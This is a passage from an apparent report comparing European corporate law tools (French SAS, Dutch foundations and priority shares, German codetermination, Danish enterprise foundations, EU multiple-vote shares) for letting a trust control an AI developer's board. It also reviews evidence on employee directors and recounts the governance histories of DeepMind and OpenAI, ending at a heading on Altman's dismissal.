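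In November 2024 France's highest civil court limited this freedom, holding that an SAS's articles can't allow a collective decision of shareholders to pass with more votes against it than for it. A foundation with few votes therefore can't outvote the other shareholders, but the articles can still give it the right to name directors without a shareholder vote. An SAS also can't list its shares on a stock exchange, so a developer that wanted to list would have to convert to another form and renegotiate the foundation's rights.

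Since 2019, French law has also recognised the mission-led company (*société à mission*). Such a company adopts social and environmental objectives in its articles, sets up a mission committee with at least one employee, and has an outside auditor check its progress, usually every two years. The committee is separate from the board and reports each year on the objectives it monitors, but it doesn't choose directors and can't block decisions. If the company neglects its mission, anyone with an interest can ask a court to make it stop using the label.

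The food company Danone became mission-led in June 2020 with the support of nearly all its shareholders. In March 2021, after pressure from activist funds, its board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. The mission committee had no say in the dismissal. An AI developer's mission committee, even one made up of eminent safety researchers, would also have no say in such a decision unless the company's articles gave it further power.

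### Dutch foundations and priority shares

In large Dutch companies, the supervisory board, the shareholders and the works council share the choice of supervisory board members. This regime applies to companies that for three years have had at least €16 million in capital and reserves, a works council and at least 100 employees in the Netherlands. The supervisory board nominates its own new members and the shareholders appoint them. For one third of the seats, the works council recommends candidates, and the supervisory board must nominate them unless it considers them unsuitable or thinks their appointment would leave the board without the right mix of people. Disputes go to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam.

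The works council can't recommend an employee of the company or an official of a union that bargains with the company, so it has to find an outsider whom employees trust. This is more like the way a trust picks directors than like German codetermination. A majority of shareholders representing at least a third of the capital can reject a nominee or dismiss the whole supervisory board. If they dismiss the board, the Enterprise Chamber appoints temporary members.

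The rules are looser for smaller private companies (BVs). Since 2012, a BV's articles can let the holders of one class of shares appoint directors, as long as every shareholder with voting rights can help choose at least one director. On a board of seven, a foundation with a single priority share (a share with special control rights) could appoint as many as six. A public company (NV) can give priority shareholders only the right to make a binding nomination, which the general meeting can override with two thirds of the votes cast if those votes represent more than half of the capital.

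A Dutch foundation (*stichting*), which has no members or owners, usually holds such a share. Its board pursues the purpose in its articles and commonly picks its own successors, like the trustees of a purpose trust. Dutch law is clearer than Delaware law about who can enforce that purpose, because it lets a public prosecutor or any interested party ask a court to remove board members for neglect or mismanagement.

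A foundation can also hold all of a company's shares and issue depositary receipts to the investors, who get the dividends while the foundation casts the votes. An AI developer could use this structure to separate money from control without creating a special class of stock. The foundation's articles would determine how much say investors have, and could instead require the foundation to follow the investors' wishes. Anyone judging such an arrangement therefore has to read the foundation's documents as well as the company's.

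### Denmark and Sweden

The Nordic countries give employees board seats at companies too small for any German rule to cover. In Denmark, the right applies once a company has averaged 35 employees over three years. Employees first vote on whether they want representation. If the vote passes, they elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, with a minimum of two, so a board with four shareholder directors gains two employee directors.

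In Swedish companies with at least 25 employees, local unions that have a collective agreement with the company appoint two directors, or three if the company has at least 1,000 employees and operates in several industries. These directors can never form a majority of the board. A start-up without a collective agreement has no employee directors, however large it grows, which is a considerable gap in an industry where unions are weak.

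Denmark also has enterprise foundations, which own or control businesses. The founder gives up the assets permanently, and the foundation has no owners. The foundation's board can generally choose its own successors, though the charter can give that power to someone else. These foundations often control listed companies by holding shares with extra votes, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does at the drug company Novo Nordisk.

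The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises these foundations. It can remove board members who break the rules, and a foundation needs its permission to change important parts of the charter. A regulator has no financial reason to overlook neglect, unlike the company and stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. But it may know little about AI, and the Danish one checks whether the board's choices were legal rather than whether they were wise.

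Sweden has no equally developed law for such foundations, and it restricts the tools they would use. One share can carry at most ten times the votes of another. A public company's articles can let an outsider appoint some directors, but the shareholders' meeting must choose more than half of the board. A foundation could therefore directly appoint a majority of the board at a private Swedish company, but would lose that right if the company went public.

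### When the appointer is a government

A private foundation's right to appoint directors raises few problems under the EU treaties, but a government's often does. The leading case is about Volkswagen. A special 1960 statute, passed when West Germany was privatising the carmaker, let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two supervisory board members for as long as they owned any shares. The statute also stopped any shareholder from casting more than 20% of the votes, and raised the majority for important decisions from 75% to 80%, so a holder of 20% could block them.

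The Commission took Germany to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Commission v Germany* (C-112/05) in October 2007 that the statute breached the free movement of capital. The Court compared the statute's appointment right with the ordinary company law rule in section 101(2). Shareholders had ten of the twenty seats at Volkswagen, so the ordinary rule would have allowed at most three appointed members, and any shareholder could have been given the right to appoint them. The statute allowed four and reserved the right for governments. Public authorities could therefore have more influence than their investment justified, which might put off investors from other countries. Germany replied that the rule protected workers and small shareholders, but the Court was not persuaded that protecting either group required government appointees.

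After Germany repealed the appointment right, Volkswagen's shareholders voted in 2009 to put a narrower one in the company's articles. Lower Saxony can appoint two members, the same number as under the unlawful statute, while it holds at least 15% of the ordinary shares. Two of ten is within the one-third cap, and the right comes from a provision that any shareholder could use.

A public shareholder's right to appoint directors can breach EU law even when it is written into the company's articles. In *Federconsumatori* (2007), the city of Milan had cut its stake in an energy company to about a third, but the articles still let it choose most of the directors. Italy's civil code allowed such articles only in favour of public shareholders, and the Court held that this also restricted the free movement of capital. The test is roughly whether the government is using a power that any shareholder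 could have.

Governments can still justify special powers on grounds such as public security. In a 2002 case about Belgian gas companies, the Court upheld an arrangement that put two government representatives on the board and let them refer decisions that conflicted with national energy policy to the minister. The procedure had short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. A government that wanted a representative on the board of a strategically important AI company would do better to copy this narrow model than Volkswagen's open-ended one. The power to choose a majority of the board would be much harder to justify.

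### The European Company and the frozen board

The European Company (*Societas Europaea*, or SE) is an EU-wide form of public company, available since 2004. It can have one board or two. Its founders must have a link to at least two member states. Before the company can register, they must negotiate with a body of employee representatives over seats on the board. The talks last up to six months, or a year if both sides agree.

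If the talks fail, fallback rules generally preserve the share of board seats employees had before. A company that converts to an SE with 450 German employees has no employee seats to preserve, so it can grow to 5,000 employees and still have none. A German AG of that size would have to give employees half the seats. A company that converts with 1,900 employees can keep their share at one third as it grows. Critics call this freezing, and it gives a growing company a reason to convert just before it reaches a threshold.

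The Court of Justice has done little to prevent it. In May 2024, the Court ruled that when a holding company had no employees at the time it became an SE, EU law didn't require negotiations after it later acquired subsidiaries with employees. The Court was stricter in a 2022 case about the software company SAP, which had converted from a German AG to an SE. It held that the conversion couldn't remove the separate ballot that unions had for their candidates.

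Under a 2019 directive, a company that moves its registration to another member state must negotiate over employee board representation if it has reached four fifths of the threshold in the country it is leaving. For Germany, that means 400 employees for the lower threshold or 1,600 for the higher. The rule doesn't cover a company that registers abroad from the start. German codetermination applies to German legal forms, so a developer that starts as a Dutch BV can hire thousands of people in Berlin without giving them seats on the BV's own board.

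None of this helps a trust that wants more seats in Germany, because the SE's rules preserve national law on special appointment rights. German law applies its one-third cap to an SE whether it has one board or two.

### Shares with extra votes

A trust without the right to appoint a majority of directors might still be able to elect a majority if its shares carry enough votes. *Directive (EU) 2024/2810* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) requires every member state to let companies adopt multiple-vote shares before joining certain trading venues. Some states had banned such shares. States had to write the directive into national law by December 5, 2026 (European Parliament, *Multiple-vote share structures*).

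The directive covers only companies that are about to list for the first time on a multilateral trading facility, a lightly regulated venue used mainly by smaller companies. States can decide whether to allow multiple-vote shares on the main exchanges or at private companies. The directive also doesn't cover non-voting shares or shares with vetoes. It probably doesn't cover a share like Anthropic's Class T stock, which carries a right to elect particular directors, because it defines a multiple-vote share by its number of votes at the general meeting.

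Each state must limit the power of the extra votes in at least one of two ways. It can cap the ratio between the strongest and weakest voting shares, or it can require certain major decisions to pass a second count, based for example on capital, in which the extra votes don't help. The second option expressly excludes the appointment and dismissal of directors, so in a state that chose only that option, one share with a million votes could in principle elect the entire board. According to the directive's preamble, states should avoid extra safeguards that would stop holders of these shares from influencing who sits on the board.

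Germany had already legalised multiple-vote shares at the end of 2023, after a 25-year ban. Section 135a of the Bundestag's *Aktiengesetz (AktG)* (1965), the Stock Corporation Act, caps them at ten votes each. At a listed company, the extra votes generally end when the holder transfers the shares, or ten years after the listing unless shareholders extend them. The shares therefore suit a founder who wants to stay in charge for a decade, but are a poor fit for a trust meant to outlast everyone now at the company.

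### A company form for the whole EU

In March 2026 the European Commission's *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* proposed another EU-wide company form, EU Inc. It would be a private company that founders could register online within 48 hours for no more than €100. The member states' ministers adopted their negotiating position on October 23 (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026). They removed the central register and the insolvency rules (Hoeijmakers, *EU Inc*, 2026).

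Employee seats have become one of the main disputes. EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that, under the ministers' version, companies would generally follow the employee participation rules of the country where they have their registered office. Governments could choose whether to apply a mechanism for companies that pass another country's threshold. Esther Lynch, head of the European Trade Union Confederation, called this "a loophole factory for multinationals".

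Lynch (2026), in *Brussels proposal risks race to the bottom on workers’ rights*, points out that the draft mentions only in its non-binding preamble that workers fall under the law of the place where they work. Duval (2026), in *EU Inc. Opens the Door to a European Delaware*, accepts that individual labour rights may survive but finds no explicit protection for works councils or board seats. Founders can already register a Dutch company and work from Berlin, but EU Inc. would make this loophole quicker and cheaper to use, and companies of any size could use it.

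The EU Inc. proposal was still not law in early December 2026. In late October, members of the European Parliament disagreed about how to protect workers, according to Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026). Negotiations with the ministers can't start until Parliament has a position. A vote had been tentatively scheduled for November 12, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) doesn't list EU Inc. among the main votes of the late November session.

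Under the draft that Lynch quotes, national law would govern only matters that neither the regulation nor the company's articles cover. If the final text keeps that rule and doesn't itself restrict who appoints directors, founders might be able to write a trust's rights into the articles without first checking them against 27 national statutes.

### Could a trust choose most of a German board?

Suppose an AI developer in Munich is an AG with 400 employees and a supervisory board of nine. Its founders want a trust with no financial stake to choose five of the members. German law has no exact equivalent of an American purpose trust, so they set up a foundation, give it one registered share, and write its appointment right into the articles.

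Section 101(2) does not allow the plan, because the foundation can appoint at most a third of the shareholders' members, or three of the nine. Section 23(5) prevents the articles from raising that limit. As the company grows, employees take some of the seats, which leaves fewer for shareholders and lowers the number the foundation can appoint.

| Employees in Germany | Board seats | Chosen by employees | Shareholders' side | Most the foundation can appoint |
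|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 501 to 2,000 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| More than 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Two seats may give the foundation more influence on the board of twelve than on the board of nine. If the six employee members vote together, the foundation's two members can join them to outvote the other four shareholder members by eight to four. Eight votes are also the two thirds needed to appoint a manager on the first ballot. A foundation that shared the staff's worries about safety could influence decisions this way, but only on matters where the staff agreed with it.

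The founders could give the foundation extra votes instead of appointment rights. If the foundation holds 10% of the shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, it casts 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%. That is normally enough to elect all nine board members at the smaller company and all the shareholder representatives at a larger one, where the chair's extra vote can break ties. The section 101(2) cap doesn't apply, because the foundation elects these members rather than appointing them.

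This gives the foundation control, but on worse terms than a dedicated class of stock would. Its share of the votes falls each time the company sells new voting shares, which an AI developer may do every year. It loses its majority if its stake falls below one eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%. The founders could slow this dilution by selling investors non-voting preferred shares, which can make up to half the capital. After a listing, the ten-year limit on extra votes also applies.

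German shareholders can also sign voting agreements, so founders with a majority could promise to elect the foundation's candidates. The promise would become less effective as the founders sold shares or new investors diluted their stake.

Even a foundation that controlled the supervisory board would have less power than Anthropic's trust. The supervisory board can't run the company itself. A Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive at any time, but a supervisory board appoints managers for terms of up to five years and can dismiss them early only for good cause. A shareholder vote of no confidence normally counts as good cause.

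Converting to a GmbH solves much of the problem while the company is small. Lexology's *Corporate Governance* (2025) describes different rules for appointing the boards of an AG and a GmbH. A GmbH's articles can let one shareholder appoint the managing directors, or fill the whole of a voluntary supervisory board. Above 500 employees, the One-Third Participation Act applies most of the AG's board rules to a GmbH, apparently including the one-third cap. The Codetermination Act, which replaces it above 2,000 employees, carries over only subsections 1 and 3 of section 101, as the English text in worker-participation.eu's *MitbestG* (2024) shows. The foundation could therefore appoint all the shareholders' members of the supervisory board at a GmbH with 400 employees, only a third of them at 1,000, and all of them again at 3,000, a result that lawmakers probably didn't intend.

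A German company that wants to list can also become a partnership limited by shares (KGaA), the form Merck and Henkel use. A general partner manages the business, and investors buy shares that don't let them replace the general partner. The foundation could own the company that acts as general partner and choose that company's directors. The KGaA's supervisory board, including its employee members, doesn't appoint the managers. The foundation would therefore choose everyone who manages the business, which is more power than the founders asked for.

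The French SAS would allow the founders the split they wanted, five seats of nine, with no employee directors whatever the company's size. But they would have to write nearly every rule on vacancies, deadlock and removal themselves, and a French court might have to fill any gaps.

A Dutch BV probably comes closest to Anthropic's arrangement. Dutch law expressly allows one class of shares to appoint a majority of the directors, provided the other voting shareholders help to choose at least one. The articles can also require the foundation's consent to any change in the foundation's rights. The regime for large Dutch companies would normally remove much of this control once the company had 100 Dutch employees for three years. However, it exempts a holding company that only manages and finances its group if most of the group's employees work outside the Netherlands.

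The Munich founders could therefore make a Dutch BV the parent company, give a Dutch foundation a priority share in it, and keep the laboratory in a German subsidiary. If the subsidiary passed 500 employees, the employees would get seats on its supervisory board but not on the parent's board, where the foundation's directors would hold the majority and decide who ran the group.

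## Results of employee seats and foundation ownership in older companies

German employees have elected members of supervisory boards since the early 1950s, and some Danish foundations have controlled large companies for even longer. Economists comparing these companies with others whose investors choose the whole board have mostly measured wages, profits, investment and survival. Their work helps show whether directors chosen by non-investors damage a business, but it offers much less evidence on whether such directors protect the public, the main reason AI developers give for having them.

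### A third of the seats in Germany

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into pay, and that the company would then struggle to raise capital. Whether they were right matters to an AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors.

The prediction is hard to test because companies with employee directors tend to be larger and older. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) got around this by studying a German reform. Until August 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then dropped the rule for corporations with 500 or fewer employees that registered from August 10 onwards, but kept it for existing ones. A small company registered in July 1994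 therefore still has employee directors, while a similar one registered that September has none. The cut-off date came from a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it, and registrations didn't jump once it had passed.

Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations registered within two years of the cut-off, using social security records of their workers' pay up to 2014. As a check, they added about 12,600 private limited companies, whose rules had not changed. They also confirmed that the law affected boards in practice, as employees of small listed corporations held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

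Pay was almost the same in both groups. Allowing for differences between their workers, the corporations with employee directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more, which could easily be chance. The main comparison rules out a gap of more than about 4%. Their fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents, were roughly 55% to 80% higher, the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling had predicted, but these estimates are very imprecise and the true difference could be small. Profits were similar, but the data did not include dividends or stock market values, so Jäger and colleagues could have missed losses to shareholders.

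Most of these companies were small, and shareholders always kept two thirds of the seats. Employee directors could see the board's papers, ask questions and argue, but they needed support from shareholder directors to win a contested vote.

### Half of the seats

In *Class Struggle inside the Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2000) compared German companies where employees held half of the supervisory board seats with companies where they held a third. They used 902 yearly observations from 1989 to 1993, drawn from the 250 largest listed non-financial stock corporations. Companies with half-employee boards had a market value, relative to the book value of their equity, that was 26% lower on average. In the published version, *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004), they put the discount at 31%.

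They also found that companies with half-employee boards had more employees and more debt. They interpret the debt as a defence by shareholders, since a company has to pay its lenders before it can spend the money on anything else. If the arrangement made employees' jobs safer, some of the value that shareholders lost went to employees rather than disappearing.

The main weakness of this research is that an effect of company size on market value can look like an effect of the board, because the law gives employees half the seats only at larger companies. Gorton and Schmid adjusted for size in several ways and still found a discount, but such adjustments are less convincing than comparing companies whose board rules differ because of when they registered. Their sample also spans German reunification, when companies had unusual reasons to restructure and employees had unusual reasons to resist.

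The two German results are compatible. Jäger and colleagues compared no employee seats with a third of the seats, mostly at small unlisted companies, while Gorton and Schmid compared a third with half at large listed ones. If both are right, employee seats cost shareholders little until employees come close to a majority. That would be a concern for a developer whose trust elects four of its seven directors, but there is little reason to expect a share-price discount of the same size, because employees may want a company to keep jobs it doesn't need and a trust has no such interest.

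In *Economic Democracy at Work*, Scarpino compared medium and large German companies with and without employee directors in 2023 and 2024. Those with employee directors paid a larger share of their value added to workers and invested slightly more. These are only correlations, and companies that already treated workers well may account for some of them.

### Finland, France and the wider record

Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991. Employees at companies with at least 150 staff could ask for representation and negotiate its form with the company. If the two sides failed to agree, employees could fill 20% of the seats on either a board or the management group, whichever the company chose. Their representatives had no say in hiring, dismissing or paying managers. According to VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance*, employees at only about 15% of the companies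 covered use this fallback right. Another 40% have a weaker arrangement, such as an advisory panel, and 45% have no representation, mostly because employers resisted.

In *Voice at Work* (2024), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below the 150-employee line before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% more at the companies covered, and profit margins did not change. Workers at those companies were also about 14% less likely to lose their jobs and end up out of work during a severe recession. Harju and colleagues think the gains came from better communication between staff and managers. The results therefore support listening to employees, but provide little evidence about letting them choose who runs a company.

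Labour relations are more hostile in France than in Germany or Finland, so France is a useful test of whether the results in those countries depend on cooperation. A 2015 law lowered the threshold for requiring employee directors from 5,000 employees in France to 1,000. In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) compared companies just above the new threshold with companies just below it, before and after the change. They found no clear effect on wages and no sign of harm to productivity, profits or investment. In most of their estimates, the share of workers on fixed-term contracts fell by one to two percentage points, from about 5%.

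The newest review, Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, also covers ten large reforms across 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019. It reports no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or national income per person, although the country-level estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. The reviewers helped write the German and Finnish studies, so their review is not an independent check on those studies. A separate team wrote the French study.

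Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons for such small effects. Employee directors are nearly always in a minority, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour laws already deal with many of the problems that board seats might solve. Unions are weaker and labour laws looser in the United States, so employee seats might matter more at an American AI company. Jäger and Schoefer leave open how seats affect innovation, which an AI developer would particularly want to know.

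### Danish companies owned by foundations

Denmark has more than 1,300 industrial foundations, about 400 of which own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, as well as Novo Nordisk, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*. Earlier studies by Steen Thomsen, a Danish economist, and others found that foundation-owned companies do quite well on profitability and stock market value, although simple economic theory suggests they should do badly because nobody at the top gets richer when profits rise.

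Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of others. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond its fortieth year, compared with 10% for other companies. Foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt, which gave them more room to absorb losses. Equity financed 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% for other companies.

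The survival figures exaggerate what foundations achieve, because founders usually donate companies that are already successful. If someone starts a business in 1950 and gives it to a foundation in 1985, it counts as a foundation-owned company that survived its first 35 years, although the foundation owned it for none of them. Businesses that failed before their founders could donate them count as companies not owned by foundations. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap in survival.

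It is fairer to compare how often companies closed or were absorbed during the study period, adjusting for size and profitability. Foundation-owned companies disappeared less often than companies overall, but not clearly less often than family-owned ones. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having any patient owner with firm control. The same selection problem affects the results on profits, since founders probably don't set up foundations to own their weakest companies.

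There is less evidence on research spending. Copenhagen Business School attributes half of Danish research to industrial foundations and their companies, but a few very large companies such as Novo Nordisk probably account for much of that. Thomsen and colleagues included research spending in a broader index of long-term behaviour, on which foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 and others 0.46. Many unlisted companies don't report their research spending, so the index can't show whether foundation ownership leads companies to do more research.

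Foundations also pay for some of the research on them. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, had helped fund the 2018 study. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, but studies by researchers without such funding would be useful.

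In ordinary years, managers left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies of similar size and profitability. After a year of losses, that difference disappeared, and managers became more likely to leave foundation-owned companies than family-owned ones. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a family finds it hard to dismiss its own members, while a foundation's board can act faster.

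### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but casts about 77% of the votes. By autumn 2025, the company's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the board preferred to add a few people and keep some continuity.

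In October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave because the board and the foundation could not agree. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chaired the foundation. Directors elected by employees kept their seats.

The other shareholders could not have blocked the change even by voting together. Directors who know that the controlling owner wants them out also have little reason to stay, so the foundation didn't need to win a contested vote. The vote took place less than a month after the announcement. The foundation used its power to make the company more competitive, which many ordinary investors would also have wanted, so the episode is weak evidence that a foundation would replace directors to make a company give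 up profits. The change also left one person chairing both the company and the body that is supposed to oversee it.

### How far the results carry over

For an investor in an AI company, the European record is fairly reassuring. Minority seats for employees have seldom done measurable harm, and companies such as Carlsberg have prospered for generations under foundation ownership. But a Danish industrial foundation's main goal is usually its company's survival, so its purpose mostly agrees with the company's commercial interests. A trust created to protect humanity might have to delay a profitable model while competitors release theirs. None of these studies tested what happens to a company when the body that appoints its directors causes such a delay.

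Employee directors lose their jobs if the company fails, and their colleagues can vote them out. At an AI company they would also know things that outsiders don't, such as whether managers had rushed a safety test. If the Finnish gains did come from better information, outside trustees can't expect the same benefit unless someone inside keeps them informed. But employees of AI developers often hold valuable stock, so their directors might side with investors more often than German employee directors do on questions such as a sale of the company.

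A Danish foundation usually owns a large block of shares, so it loses money if it chooses bad directors. It also answers to a public supervisor. A trust whose only share is worth nothing has no money at risk and no comparable supervisor, so its trustees may suffer only embarrassment if they choose badly.

Such a trust has no financial stake in the company, by design. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to the Danish model because it owns about a quarter of its company's stock. That stake gives the foundation a strong financial reason to watch the managers carefully, but also makes it expensive to slow them down.

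## DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 to 2023

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They were among the first AI developers to try to keep an investor from controlling what they built. They started with a contract and later asked for a different kind of board.

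### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares after the sale, so it could choose every director. The ethics board was separate from the board of directors, and any power it had came from a contract.

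Hodson described that contract, citing anonymous sources, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put DeepMind's core AGI technology under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. One source close to both companies said all three founders sat on the panel. Nobody published a list of members. In January 2017 DeepMind would not tell the Guardian who they were or whether they had ever met, according to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

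The agreement's one strength was that it separated control of a particular technology from ownership of the shares. But it covered only AGI, "whenever it may be created" in Hodson's words, and people in the field disagree about what would count as AGI. Until AGI was created, Google could run DeepMind as it ran its other subsidiaries.

In 2016 Suleyman promised that nobody would ever link patients' data from DeepMind's health business to Google accounts. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the business, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent.

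The health business had its own panel of unpaid outside reviewers who could speak publicly. One of them, Mike Bracken, asked for powers like those of a non-executive director. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at the request and that Bracken resigned over it, though DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members were better off than directors because they owed no duty of confidentiality. They could therefore embarrass the company, but they could not vote on the transfer to Google, as a director could have.

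### Why Google could refuse

DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (The Verge, 2021) summarises Parmy Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal that the founders had suggested a nonprofit structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In her book *Supremacy* (2024), Olson describes their plan for a "global interest company" with independent directors. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind told its staff in late April.

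The independent directors were difficult to arrange because Google held all the votes. British law lets holders of a majority of the votes dismiss a director regardless of what the company has promised, and lets holders of three quarters rewrite the company's articles. Google could therefore have dismissed any outsiders it appointed. To make their seats secure, it would have had to give someone else votes or move the business into a company without shareholders. Either step meant giving up control of a business it had bought and was still funding. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after it had spent so much.

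The founders had been in a stronger position in 2013, when they could still refuse to sell. According to Hodson, they had plenty of cash and didn't need Google's money. Once they had sold, their main threat was to leave. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, because many researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google and might have followed him to a competitor. That power may explain why Google interfered so little with DeepMind's research, but it did not get the founders any independent directors.

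After the talks ended, a Google council made up mostly of the company's senior executives oversaw the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He also became chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet, so he may keep much of his influence. But that influence is personal, so he can't pass it to a successor as he could a board seat.

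### OpenAI's self-appointing board

Google's position in AI was one reason for founding OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that somebody would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this message and other emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

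Altman described the proposed board in a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and chose which messages to include. The organisation would be a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would be its first directors and would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

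The directors of a self-appointing board like this one elect their colleagues and successors, and no shareholders can vote them out. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, usually only the directors and a state attorney general can sue over a breach of a nonprofit director's duties. Investors therefore could not take over the board, but outsiders also had few ways to correct it.

Donors to OpenAI got no extra board votes for their money. In 2017 Elon Musk said he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, according to notes by his co-founder Greg Brockman that appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk still had only one vote on the board, although he could stop funding the organization.

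### How many directors Musk would choose

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Musk to create a for-profit company. They then spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

On September 4, Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison to OpenAI, discussed a proposal to let Musk always choose three directors or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. Nine days later, Musk asked to choose four directors. Formally, the right would belong to holders of the first round of preferred stock, but Musk would own most of that stock. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, whom Musk expected to be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

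With three seats each, Musk and the other founders could block one another. The fourth seat would give Musk's side a four-to-three majority, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

Musk added that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to twelve and perhaps to sixteen, where his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But under his proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could keep a newcomer out. Musk may well have meant to give up control, but his four appointees could have kept the board at seven and held their majority for as long as they liked.

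Sutskever and Brockman reached a similar conclusion. On September 20 they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he now intended. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations and did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and the talks ended.

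The argument then moved to the nonprofit's board. By OpenAI's account, Zilis said in October that Musk wanted two more seats, along with promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to leave for some time and not to recruit colleagues if they left. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed. In November they privately considered removing Musk from the board. Brockman wrote "we want him out", but also that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. They did not remove him, and he resigned in February 2018. He later sued over OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, and the case went to trial in spring 2026.

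A self-appointing board can expel its own members, so even the largest donor keeps his seat only while enough colleagues want him there. Altman's seat depended on his colleagues in the same way in 2023.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI still needed money, so in March 2019 it announced a company that could take investment while the nonprofit stayed in charge. The company capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

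By 2023, OpenAI's directors controlled the business through several entities. They ran the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and chose their own successors. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which controlled a holding company in which the nonprofit, employees and investors all had financial stakes. The holding company owned most of the operating business, and Microsoft had a minority stake in that business. Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 and a further $10 billion in early 2023, could not elect or remove any director.

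OpenAI's website advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and the partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit. The commercial licences also excluded any AGI. Investors accepted these terms, which suggests that a developer can raise very large sums without giving investors board votes.

Most of OpenAI's staff moved from the nonprofit to one of the companies below it and received equity there. The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled a business whose employees would become rich if it grew. The business rented its computing power from Microsoft.

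### The dismissal of Sam Altman

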